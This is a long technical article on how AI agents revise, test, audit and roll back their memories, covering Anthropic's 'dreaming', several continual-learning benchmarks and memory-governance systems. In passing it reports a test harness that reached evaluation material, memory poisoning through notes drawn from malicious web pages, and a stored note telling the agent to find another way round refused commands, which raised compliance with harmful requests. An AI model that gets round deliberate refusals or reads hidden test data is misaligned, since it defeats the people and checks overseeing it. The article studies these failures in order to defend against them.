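The best-controlled result compares each model's scores with and without memory. IT之家 reports that on database questions from Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for improvement over a series of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it. Sonnet with memory did far better than Opus without it. IT之家 also reports that stronger models worked out on their own how to turn a failure into a tested rule. The scores are good evidence that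 memory helped on these questions, but they don't separate the effect of dreaming from that of ordinary notes.

### Two games of Pokémon

The study's most widely reported comparison uses *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which players earn badges by defeating the leaders of gyms. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) gives these figures after about 10,000 steps:

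| Model | Files | Characters | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | Almost 1 million | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | About 43,000 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, item and character. Its notes quickly went out of date, and it spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it spent 17 straight steps only creating and deleting files. Fable 5 recorded the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out, and left out anything it could read off the screen, such as its money or position.

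This is sensible advice about what to write down, but the comparison can't show that shorter notes led to the extra badges. Fable 5 is more than a year newer and would probably have played better with any notes. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, also points out that each model played one game and that the developer itself described the games. A better test would have one model play with each set of note-taking habits, or start both models from the same folder of notes, and repeat each game many times.

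### A building on the wrong side of the mountain

Dreaming comes up later in the game, when the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, stands near the entrance. Claude wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side, so whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain.

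A player can drop down a ledge near the entrance but can't easily climb back up. According to Qubit, the agent with the wrong note fell from this ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town. It never reached Cerulean City, on the far side.

The researchers then ran a dream on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, then found and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, the agent went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

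The mechanism is convincing because the wrong note explains why the agent kept making the same mistake. This is the self-reinforcing error that Du described, and dreaming ended it without being given the right answer. But one failure and one success are weak evidence of how often dreaming helps. If the note made no difference and each run had an even chance of reaching the city, this pair of results would still occur one time in four. The case also can't show how often dreaming makes a correct note wrong.

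### A wiki from 350,000 documents

In the largest test, Claude built a wiki from the internal documents of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May 2026. The roughly 350,000 documents contained about 420 million tokens, according to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026).

The researchers tested the result with 25 questions. IT之家 reports that the score rose from 13% to 48% as dreaming grew from 2 sessions to 128, and that combining the wiki with search raised the score from 54% to 61%. A summary on a Korean developer forum, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), gives 53% for search alone and explains that the percentages count grading criteria met, not questions answered. It says the wiki brought no clear benefit on a task that mostly required finding a single document.

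The rise from 13% to 48% is less impressive when compared with the score for search. If the figures come from the same test, the finished wiki alone did worse than searching the original documents. Adding the wiki to search raised the score by seven or eight points, but with only 25 questions, that gain could be partly due to chance.

The wiki seems to help most when an answer has to combine several sources. For questions of this kind about mergers and acquisitions, Portfolio reports 87% accuracy with the wiki and 73% with direct document search.

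These gains have to be weighed against the cost of the revision. Anthropic bills dreams at its normal rate per token, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. Reading the Stainless documents once would take 420 million tokens. If the wiki then saved 20,000 tokens per question (an invented figure), recovering that cost would take 21,000 questions. This might be worthwhile for a company that asks thousands of questions about the same collection. For a small project, searching the originals is probably cheaper.

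### Checking notes against logs

Let $m_k$ be the notes after $k$ revisions and $L$ the unchanged session logs. If a system rewrites its notes using only the previous version, then $m_{k+1} = f(m_k)$, and later rewrites can't recover a detail that an earlier one dropped, as with MemAgent. A dream also reads the logs, so $m_{k+1} = g(m_k, L)$, and it can recover the detail from them.

An invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each revision spoils a share $c$ of the correct notes, and checking the logs repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones. The share of wrong notes, $w$, then follows

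$$w_{k+1} = (1-r)\,w_k + c\,(1-w_k),$$

and for $r > 0$ it settles at $c/(c+r)$. With $c = 5\%$ and no wrong notes at the start, the results are as follows.

| Revisions | Notes rewritten from notes ($r = 0$) | Notes checked against logs ($r = 60\%$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 7.7% |

The repair rate $r$ depends on whether a dream reads the sessions that the notes came from. A dream reads at most 100 sessions, so an agent that has worked through thousands will have many notes from sessions the dream doesn't read. If each dream could check only a third of the notes, chosen at random, $r$ would fall to 20% and the share of wrong notes would settle at 20%.

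This partly addresses the problem in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, where agents that had to consolidate their episodes did worse than agents that mostly kept them. A dream can restore lost details, and the developer can discard a bad revision. But a dream also consolidates notes by merging them and drawing general rules from them, and some bad rules contradict nothing in the logs. If every logged test run needed Redis, the rule "start the project's services before running any tests" would fit the logs but could still be wrong for the next set of tests.

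A log also records only what the agent saw. If a project dropped Redis yesterday and no session has touched the project since, the log won't include the change. When Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent received a high rating for an unreasonable refund, the log recorded the rating correctly, but a dream that looked for successful patterns could turn that refund into a policy.

The score in the Stainless test rose over many rounds of revision, which gives some reason for optimism. But later sessions may also have covered more of the documents, which could hide any damage to what was already in the wiki. A direct test would run one agent through a long series of tasks under three conditions: searching its raw logs, rewriting its notes from earlier notes, and checking its notes against the logs.

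Checking notes against logs also requires keeping the logs. Managed Agents transcripts remain until the developer deletes them, and Anthropic excludes dreams from its zero-data-retention arrangement unless the developer hosts the agents. Deleting a conversation at a customer's request could therefore remove the only evidence that a note drawn from it is wrong.

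## AgentCL and Continual Learning Bench: measuring whether an agent has learned

An agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them, as Lorica points out. A strong model may have started at 95%. A rising score is also weak evidence of learning, because the later tasks may be easier. To find out whether an agent has learned anything, a tester has to run it on the same tasks again with its memory wiped before each one, as in the comparison of Claude's database scores with and without memory.

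### Gain, plasticity, stability and generalisation

If $r_t$ is the agent's score on task $t$ with memory and $r_t^0$ is its score on the same task without it, the gain on that task is $g_t$, and the average gain over $N$ tasks is $G$:

$$g_t = r_t - r_t^0, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} g_t$$

In this invented example, an agent answers six questions about a company's database. After the third question, the company renames some of the tables.

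| Question | With memory | Without memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 (tables renamed) | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

An agent that scored 0.70 on every question, with or without memory, would be more useful to the company, but its gain would be zero.

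Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the gain into two parts at changes like the renaming. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change, when the agent has only its older experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, when it has had some feedback on the new conditions. If $F$ is the set of first tasks after a change and $W$ is the set of tasks with such feedback, a simple version is

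$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F} g_t, \qquad \text{plasticity} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} g_t.$$

Here stability is −0.10, from question 4, and plasticity is 0.325, the average of questions 2, 3, 5 and 6. Question 1 belongs to neither set because the memory was still empty. The agent learns quickly, but its old notes mislead it when the tables change. This kind of stability measures how well the agent reuses old knowledge in new conditions. To measure forgetting in the usual sense, the tester would also have to repeat the old tasks.

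Generalisation is the gain on a set $H$ of tasks unlike any the agent has met, with the memory frozen in its final state $M_T$:

$$G_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \left[ r_i(M_T) - r_i(\varnothing) \right]$$

If the agent scored 0.38 with its memory and 0.36 without it on questions about other companies' databases, $G_{\text{new}}$ would be 0.02. The agent would have learned a lot about one database but almost nothing about databases in general.

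### AgentCL: deciding what one task can teach the next

A gain near zero can mean that the memory is bad or that the earlier tasks produced nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by controlling how the tasks relate. In its compositional streams, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or working procedures that later tasks can reuse. Its naive streams, like most ordinary lists of tasks, don't guarantee anything reusable.

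Shu and colleagues draw their coding streams from problem sets such as HumanEval-Pro, which suits this purpose because its harder problems build on the solutions to simpler ones. An agent that saved a working function from the simpler problem can call it in the harder one. Other streams cover research questions and language reasoning.

All the memory designs compared in the study keep experience outside the model's weights. The study also introduces its own design, MemProbe, to find out which design choices matter. MemProbe stores records of past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out unreliable experiences when it consolidates its memory.

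The memory designs were hard to tell apart on the naive streams, so a developer who tested only on those could have concluded that the choice of memory hardly matters. The compositional streams showed much more clearly which designs helped an agent learn something new. On naive streams and on tasks outside the stream, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

A compositional stream has the opposite bias, since it guarantees that remembering will be useful. Real work lies in between, so a developer needs results from both kinds of stream. *PATH-Bench* (2026) instead uses experiments to estimate how much each task helps or harms performance on another. It then tests agents after a history of mostly helpful tasks and after one of mostly harmful tasks.

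### Continual Learning Bench: six jobs with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues designed each job around facts that a model can't know from its training but can discover as it works. The six jobs are answering database questions, fixing software, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, predicting sales and playing poker. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each one.

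In the database job, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of the agent's notes become false. In the radio job, transmitters stop sending for long periods, and an agent that looks only at the latest of 90 scans will miss the silent ones.

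To combine jobs with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the most the agent could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r} - \bar{r}^{0}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{0}}$$

In the invented example, with a maximum of 1, this is $0.20/0.65$, or 31%. They also report a normalised score, on which 0% is the performance of GPT-5.4 without memory and 100% is the maximum. These are some of the results from June 2026, in percent, with the cost of a run:

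| Memory | Model | Score | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, one long session | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 |
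| ACE, an evolving playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |

The simplest method, keeping the whole history in the context window, got the best result, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, though, Mem0 gained just as much for the same price, and the margins of error on those two gains are 6 and 9 points. The jobs are also only tens of tasks long, whereas an agent that works for months can't fit its whole history in the context window.

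A tester needs both columns because a system can have a larger gain just by starting from a lower score. In the two Notepad rows, Sonnet's gain was more than twice GPT-5.4's, but its score was lower because it did much worse with an empty notepad.

Sonnet's notepad was the most stable system when conditions changed, but it adapted less well to new information. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, showed almost no stability. A common failure was holding on to a wrong early belief after feedback contradicted it. No system learned much on the outbreak studies. The experts had judged the pattern learnable, but until some system finds it, a gain of zero there could be due to the job as much as to the agents.

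### Continual-ARC: the right rule, stored and not shown

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses puzzles in which the agent must work out a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A program generates a new grid each time a rule comes back, so the agent can reuse the rule but not its old answer. The main stream has 25 rules, and each appears eight times, with gaps in between.

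The agent pays one point for each wrong answer and each demonstration it requests. A puzzle that it fails to solve costs 16 points, the full budget. If it solves a puzzle after three demonstrations and one wrong answer, it has used 4/16, or 25%. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it 100 new puzzles based on the old rules and 100 based on rules it has never met. If $U$ is the average share of the budget it uses and $U_0$ is the share it uses when they wipe its memory before every puzzle, the saving is

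$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}.$$

Once GLM-5.3 Flash had seen every type of puzzle, it still used an average of 13.6% of its budget on each puzzle it solved, compared with 17.5% without memory. An agent with perfect memory would have used none. The model ran in prime-agent, the harness Lorica described, which loaded the right rule only 40 of the 154 times that rule was in the store.

Other combinations of model and harness failed at an earlier step. The prime-agent harness kept an entry for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which GPT-6 Luna never did. A second harness, hermes-agent, loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained only general advice.

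The table shows the savings on the two final tests.

| What carries over | Model | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 25% | 0% |
| Demonstrations it has already paid for | GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | −2% |
| Notes, with instructions to save a tested program for each rule | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
| The agent's own notes | Qwen3.5-9B | −1% | −1% |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

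Replaying old demonstrations, which requires no judgement, saved more than the agent's own notes. Explicit instructions about what to record closed that gap, so the model could write useful notes but didn't do so without those instructions. On new rules, none of the savings from notes was distinguishable from zero.

Only training the weights helped with new rules, which supports the view that weights suit skills better than notes do. Training had an advantage in this comparison, because Qwen learned from a stronger model that had expert instructions. But notes written by that same teacher, with the instructions, saved Qwen 34% on old rules and nothing measurable on new ones. Training also partly taught Qwen how to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in prime-agent and 31 in a plain loop without tools. After training, it solved between 47 and 52 in prime-agent,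 more than the 31 it had solved in the plain loop, so it had learned something about the puzzles too. Lenton and colleagues tested mostly small models on the easiest of their three sets of puzzles, and stronger models may take better notes.

### How many tasks it takes to test one change

These benchmarks evaluate a memory system over a whole stream of tasks. A developer deciding whether to accept one proposed edit only needs to know whether the agent does worse with the edit than without it. Both versions of the agent should start every test task from a saved copy of their memory, and the tester should discard anything they write to memory during the test.

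Suppose the agent solves 70% of tasks now and the edit would lower this to 65%. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the edit changes nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

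where $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$ come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With $p_1 = 0.70$ and $p_2 = 0.65$,

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.21 + 0.2275)}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}080.$$

Running both versions on the same tasks is cheaper. A task that both versions solve, or both fail, says nothing about which is better, so only the tasks with different outcomes matter. If a share $\psi$ of outcomes differ and the net fall is $\delta$, the number of tasks is

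$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{\psi} + z_\beta\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose 10% of tasks succeed only with the old memory and 5% succeed only with the new one. Then $\psi = 0.15$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n \approx 370$. That makes 740 runs in all, compared with 2,160 for separate samples.

Using the same tasks saves less when the agent's results are inconsistent. An agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time by chance, which raises $\psi$. If the two outcomes differ on 30% of tasks, the test needs about 740 tasks. If the two outcomes on a task are unrelated, they will differ on 44% of tasks, and using the same tasks saves nothing.

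Few experiments on agent memory are this large. Reddy compared deletion rules on 100 tasks, and the Stainless test had 25 questions. With 100 tasks and 15% of outcomes different, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the fall is at least about 9.5 points.

### Twenty small losses

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) points out that most methods for improving agents are tested for a single round of improvement on a fixed benchmark. A deployed agent changes its memory repeatedly, and small losses can accumulate.

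Suppose every edit lowers the success rate by one point. The test with 370 tasks has only about a 13% chance of detecting a loss that small, so the developer will accept most of these edits. After 20 accepted edits, the agent's success rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, although no single comparison had much chance of raising an alarm. Comparing each version with a fixed reference version as well changes this:

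| Accepted edits | True success rate | Chance of an alarm, compared with the previous version | Chance of an alarm, compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 65% | 13% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% | over 99% |

The table assumes that 15% of outcomes differ in every comparison. A larger test doesn't remove the problem, since detecting a one-point loss with 80% power would take more than 9,000 tasks. Comparing with the previous version can still help find a single edit that does a lot of damage.

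This works only if the reference version stays fixed from one edit to the next. If the developer replaces it after every accepted edit, it is always the same as the previous version. The developer still has to replace it occasionally, because a project may change so much that the old tests no longer match the job. The no-memory baseline doesn't go out of date in the same way, and running it on current tasks shows whether the whole store still does more good than harm.

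### Wearing out the test

All these calculations assume that nobody chose the edits by looking at the test tasks. Suppose a system tries 20 edits that make no real difference and keeps any that appear to improve the score at the 5% level. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one edit passes would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The chance is somewhat lower in practice because the edits are tested on the same tasks. An edit that passes this way just happens to suit those tasks, so if the system keeps using them to choose edits, the recorded score can keep rising while the agent gets no better at anything else.

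Reusing the same tasks for every check also repeats any gap in the test. If the instruction never to call the production database matters on one task in 1,000, a random set of 370 tasks has a 69% chance of including no such task, and then none of the 20 checks would detect the loss of the instruction. With new tasks for each check, the chance that all 20 sets leave it out is below 0.1%. A person would still have to notice the failure, because a single failed task has little effect on an average.

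A developer can therefore use one set of tasks to choose edits and reserve another for occasional comparisons with the reference version. The reserved set stays useful longer if the developer sees only whether a version passed, not which tasks it failed. A generator like the one in Continual-ARC can supply new tasks, but few real jobs have such a generator. Lenton and colleagues also keep 50 rules private to verify results that other researchers submit. The agent must not have access to the test material either. In an early run, one of the harnesses they tested reached the evaluation, so they now confine each one.

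## SSGM, ChronoMem and L3M: checking, logging and undoing memory updates

A test of whether a memory edit makes an agent worse helps only if it runs before the edit takes effect and can block it. In many agents, the model that writes a note also decides whether to save it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute much of memory drift to this arrangement in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. In their example, a user says they like mildly spicy food. One rewrite changes this to "likes spicy food" and a later one to "loves very spicy food", until the agent recommends ghost pepper wings.

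Lam and colleagues proposed SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory) in March 2026. It separates changing the memory from governing it. A layer of checks sits between the agent and its memory store, so the agent can request entries and propose changes but can't access the store directly. Lam and colleagues support the design with some mathematics but report no experiments.

### SSGM's checks on writing and reading

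SSGM compares each proposed change $\Delta M$ with a set of protected facts, $M_{\text{core}}$:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{write}}(\Delta M, M_{\text{core}}) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } \Delta M \text{ contradicts } M_{\text{core}} \\ \Delta M & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another would compare notes with the core. If the core contains a rule against calling the production database directly, the check should refuse a note that recommends doing so. It would accept the false note about skipping the API tests unless a core fact contradicts it.

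The check can also reject a correct update. If "the API tests need Redis" is a core fact and the project drops Redis, a new note recording the change contradicts the core. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who changes address, and they leave open how a system should tell drift from a genuine update. The core therefore works best as a short list of rules that someone is willing to maintain by hand.

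When the agent searches its memory, SSGM drops any result that the user isn't allowed to read or that isn't fresh enough. It calculates an entry's freshness $w$ from the time $\Delta\tau$ since the entry was last used:

$$w(\Delta\tau) = e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^\kappa}$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set how fast freshness falls, and an entry needs a freshness of at least $\theta$ to appear in the results. With $\eta = 30$ days, $\kappa = 1$ and $\theta = 0.1$, an entry disappears from the results after 69 days without use. Protected rules would need an exemption, since they can easily go unused for that long. A false note that the agent reads every week, however, stays fresh.

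Lam and colleagues also want every entry to carry a cryptographic proof of its origin, although their formula for the search filter omits this condition. Such a proof would help against planted notes, but it confirms only where an entry came from, so it would not catch an agent's own mistakes.

These checks take time. Lam and colleagues suggest that a system could accept changes immediately and clean them up in the background. This would keep the agent responsive but let it act on a bad note in the meantime.

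### Rebuilding from the raw record

SSGM keeps an append-only record of raw observations beside the memory that the agent edits. Every $N$ steps, a process corrects the memory against this record, much as a dream checks Claude's notes against its session logs. Suppose each consolidation adds at most $\epsilon$ of error and each correction brings the total error down to at most $\rho$. After $T$ consolidations, the limits are

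$$\text{drift} \le T\epsilon \text{ without correction}, \qquad \text{drift} \le N\epsilon + \rho \text{ with it.}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $N = 10$ and $\rho = 0.02$, the limits after 100 steps are 1.00 and 0.12. But the theorem assumes that every correction succeeds, which an experiment would need to establish. Lam and colleagues list bounded drift as a hypothesis to test over more than 100 turns of conversation. They also predict that access rules will reduce leaks between users without harming ordinary work, and that contradiction checks will measurably slow memory writes.

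To measure drift, they convert the memory and the truth into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compare the two:

$$\delta = 1 - \text{sim}(E(M_T), E(K_{\text{true}}))$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $K_{\text{true}}$ is an ideal that the raw record stands in for. Lam and colleagues call $\delta$ a proxy, and it is a weak proxy for behaviour. Suppose a store's embedding is the average of 200 unrelated entry embeddings. Replacing one entry with another unrelated one gives $\delta = 1 - 199/200 = 0.005$. If the new entry resembles the old one, as "skip the tests before every commit" resembles "run the tests before every commit", $\delta$ is even smaller. At a similarity of 0.9, it is 0.0005.

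The measure can also raise false alarms, because even an accurate short lesson reads very differently from the long log it came from. It might detect a wholesale change in a store's subject matter with little compute, but it can't replace running the agent.

### ChronoMem: going back to an earlier memory

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a system for undoing memory changes. The system works with Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for building agents. Every time the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the whole store, a record of the event and a short description of the change. The agent can read only the version marked as current, so a rollback restores an old snapshot and marks it as current.

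Restoring the whole store keeps its entries consistent with one another, but it removes more than the faulty entry. If a false note entered at version 40 and the store is now at version 100, returning to version 39 also discards the 60 later changes. Google's hosted memory service can instead restore a single memory by its revision number.

With ChronoMem, a user can describe the version they want, for example by asking to go back to before a conversation about a trip to Paris. ChronoMem searches the descriptions twice, once for shared words and once for similar meaning, and combines the two rankings:

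$$\text{RRF}(v) = \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_{\text{words}}(v)} + \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_{\text{meaning}}(v)}$$

A version that ranks third in both searches scores $2/63 \approx 0.0317$. It beats a version that ranks first for words and tenth for meaning, which scores $1/61 + 1/70 \approx 0.0307$. Another model then reorders the best candidates.

Su and colleagues adapted two memory benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, to test this. The agent read the whole history before it was asked to go back.

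| Result | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Right version ranked first | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Right version in the top five | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| Chosen version at most two steps away | 31.2% | 58.0% |

(The paper's text gives 39.4% and 65.2% for the first two MemoryAgentBench results.) On LoCoMo, ChronoMem picked the wrong version about four times out of five. These errors are especially risky because ChronoMem deletes all versions later than the one it restores, so the user can't simply return to the present if it goes back too far. Someone might be able to rebuild the lost versions from the event log, but the published rollback procedure has no such step. It would be safer to keep the later versions and show the user what will change before rolling back. Rolling back by version number avoids the search.

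Restoring the memory still produced better answers than leaving it unrestored. With Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score for questions about the earlier state was 36.1% on LoCoMo after a ChronoMem rollback. It was 28.9% when the agent searched the unrestored memory, and 19.3% when it had the full history and an instruction to ignore later events. On MemoryAgentBench, accuracy was 53.8% with ChronoMem and 35.5% with search. Two other small models showed similar gains. Choosing the wrong version probably did limited harm to the answers because neighbouring versions contain many of the same facts.

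Su and colleagues don't report how often the answers still used later information. They also discarded rollback requests that didn't clearly identify one version, and real users' requests may be vaguer.

### L3M: a log that keeps its mistakes

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, present a system from Amazon for running agents that can go back without deleting what came later. Each agent has an append-only Log of its prompts, messages, tool calls and results, which only the harness can write. The text that the model sees, $V_t$, is computed afresh from the Log $L_t$ by a fixed function:

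$$V_t = f(L_t)$$

Suppose record 6 contains a wrong conclusion. To rewind, the harness keeps record 6 and adds record 7, which makes the function leave record 6 out. The model then continues as if the conclusion had never existed, while an auditor can read both the mistake and the decision to undo it. Keeping the original records also limits the damage from compaction. If a summary drops the production-database rule, the original message is still in the Log, so the harness could supply it again.

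L3M can also fork an agent by starting a new agent from any point in the original's Log. A developer could use two forks from the same record to compare an edited memory with the original.

The system is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about code. Eisenach and colleagues prove, for instance, that after a rewind, nothing later than the chosen point remains in the model's view. The proofs cover particular checks rather than the whole system, and they don't address whether a note is true. To reproduce a past request exactly, an auditor would also need some model-specific instructions that the Log doesn't store.

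Agents with the same role share a file of lasting memories. Each agent can edit its own copy, but only a person can publish changes to the shared file. This stops one agent's mistake from spreading automatically, but people don't always look closely at what they approve. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users accept about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

Their experiments tested coding agents on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, not memory, but they give some idea of how much extra computation a gate requires. When a second model reviewed every shell command, model calls rose by roughly 85% and tokens by about 50%, with no measurable change in the success rate.

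### Why missing sources defeat both audit and recovery

Research on checking and undoing memory updates is scarce. In a June 2026 survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues recorded which stages of a memory's life each work covers.

| Stage | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | 269 |
| Write | 200 |
| Audit | 88 |
| Validate | 87 |
| Forget | 66 |
| Rollback | 27 |

Only 6% of the works include any form of rollback, and none reports how often recovery from a bad memory succeeds or what resources it requires. Ding and colleagues aimed many of their searches at this kind of work, so a lack of searching is unlikely to explain the shortage. The 27 works counted as including rollback cover three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, which they consider the rarest. However, the share of works that cover forgetting,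 audit or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

Audit and rollback both depend on provenance, the record of where an entry came from and how it changed. Suppose a store contains the rule "start the project's services before running any tests", which a model wrote by merging three notes. One note came from a web page that later turns out to be malicious. If entries link to their sources, a program can list every entry derived from the page. If each action also links to the entries in use at the time, the program can list the affected sessions.

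Without those links, an auditor has only a plausible sentence and perhaps a date. They can't tell which other entries the page influenced, so they must either guess or restore the whole store to its state before the agent read the page. Consolidation makes this worse, because a model's summary of text from an untrusted page looks like the agent's own conclusion.

### Running one complete update

One update loop can combine these parts, as in this example with invented figures. A team's coding agents share a store that holds 196 entries and is capped at 200. The raw episodes stay in a separate archive that the agents can read but not change. After 100 tasks, a model reads the new episodes and proposes 20 changes: 12 additions, five updates and three deletions.

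**Source check.** Every proposal must cite lines in the archive. A program confirms that the lines exist, and a model judges whether they support the change. The loop rejects three additions because two cite lines that don't exist and the third relies entirely on instructions from a web page.

**Conflict check.** The loop rejects two changes and notifies a person. One is an update that would allow direct calls to the production database for reports, contrary to a protected rule. The other would delete another protected rule because no agent has used it for three months. A proposed addition, that the API tests no longer use Redis, conflicts with an ordinary note. The current configuration file supports the addition, so the loop converts it into an update of that note. Eight additions, five updates and two deletions remain.

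**Size check.** These changes would bring the store to 202 entries, so the loop also moves the two entries with the lowest value per byte to the archive.

The test runs the agent on the same 370 tasks with the candidate memory, a fixed reference version and an empty memory. That is enough tasks to have a good chance of detecting a five-point fall in the success rate. The agent solves 265 tasks with the candidate, 259 with the reference version and 220 with the empty memory. Compared with the reference version, the candidate gains 30 tasks and loses 24. This gives no sign of harm, but the result is still compatible with a true fall of up to about 1.6 points.

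The loop also makes 200 harmful requests. The agent complies with six with the reference memory, seven with the current memory and 19 with the candidate. By testing smaller and smaller parts of the batch, the loop traces the increase to an updated note: "When a command is refused, look for another way to reach the goal." This is good advice when a tool is broken, but the agent should not try to get around a deliberate refusal.

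The loop rejects that note and tests the rest again. They pass, so it accepts 14 of the 20 proposals and the two removals to the archive. The store now holds exactly 200 entries.

The loop writes 22 records to the log, one for each proposal and each removal. Each record contains the old and new text, the cited episodes, the check results and the reason for the decision. The loop also saves a numbered snapshot of the new store.

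**Rollback trigger.** The loop restores the previous snapshot if the agents solve 58 or fewer of the next 100 comparable tasks. If their true success rate is still 70%, the chance of a needless rollback is below 1%. If it has fallen to 60%, the chance of a rollback is about 38% in the first set of 100 tasks and about 76% over three sets. A single violation of a protected rule stops the agents immediately.

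The parts of the loop have very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Keep raw episodes | Experiment: agents that mostly kept episodes beat agents forced to consolidate them |
| Limit the store | Experiment: EHRAgent did better with 248 selected entries than with 1,012. The figure of 200 is arbitrary |
| Check sources | Partly tested: CURATOR's check on origin stopped planted entries in its main trust test. Checking cited lines in this way is a proposal |
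| Check conflicts | Proposal from SSGM |
| Test against a fixed reference version | Proposal, based on standard statistics |
| Test harmful requests | Experiments found the problem; using the test as a gate is a proposal |
| Accept or refuse | Experiment: Xiong and colleagues' agents did better when a strict check kept out wrong responses |
| Log every decision | Proposal. L3M has proofs about its Log, but no experiment on memory |
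| Restore a snapshot | Experiment: ChronoMem |
| Trigger the rollback automatically | Proposal |

The parts may not work well together, even if each works separately. Running the two tests, finding the harmful note and testing again could also take about 3,300 runs just to approve lessons from 100 tasks. That might be reasonable for a store shared by thousands of agents. A small team would probably use a short test for each batch and save the full test for occasional comparisons.

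### Two hundred entries can all change

The cap doesn't stop drift. This batch added or rewrote 12 entries, and at that rate, 17 batches could change all 200 without exceeding the cap.

The comparison with the fixed reference version guards against this only for behaviour that the tests cover. Protected rules also need a simpler check, in which a program confirms that each rule is still in the store word for word. That confirms only the wording, so the tests should include situations in which the agent has to obey the rules.

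### A complete history keeps growing

Although the active store is bounded, its history grows without limit. If an entry takes up 500 bytes and a log record 1 KB, each batch adds about 122 KB of records and snapshots. If each batch also includes 100 episodes of 200 KB, they add another 20 MB, or about 1 GB a year with one batch a week.

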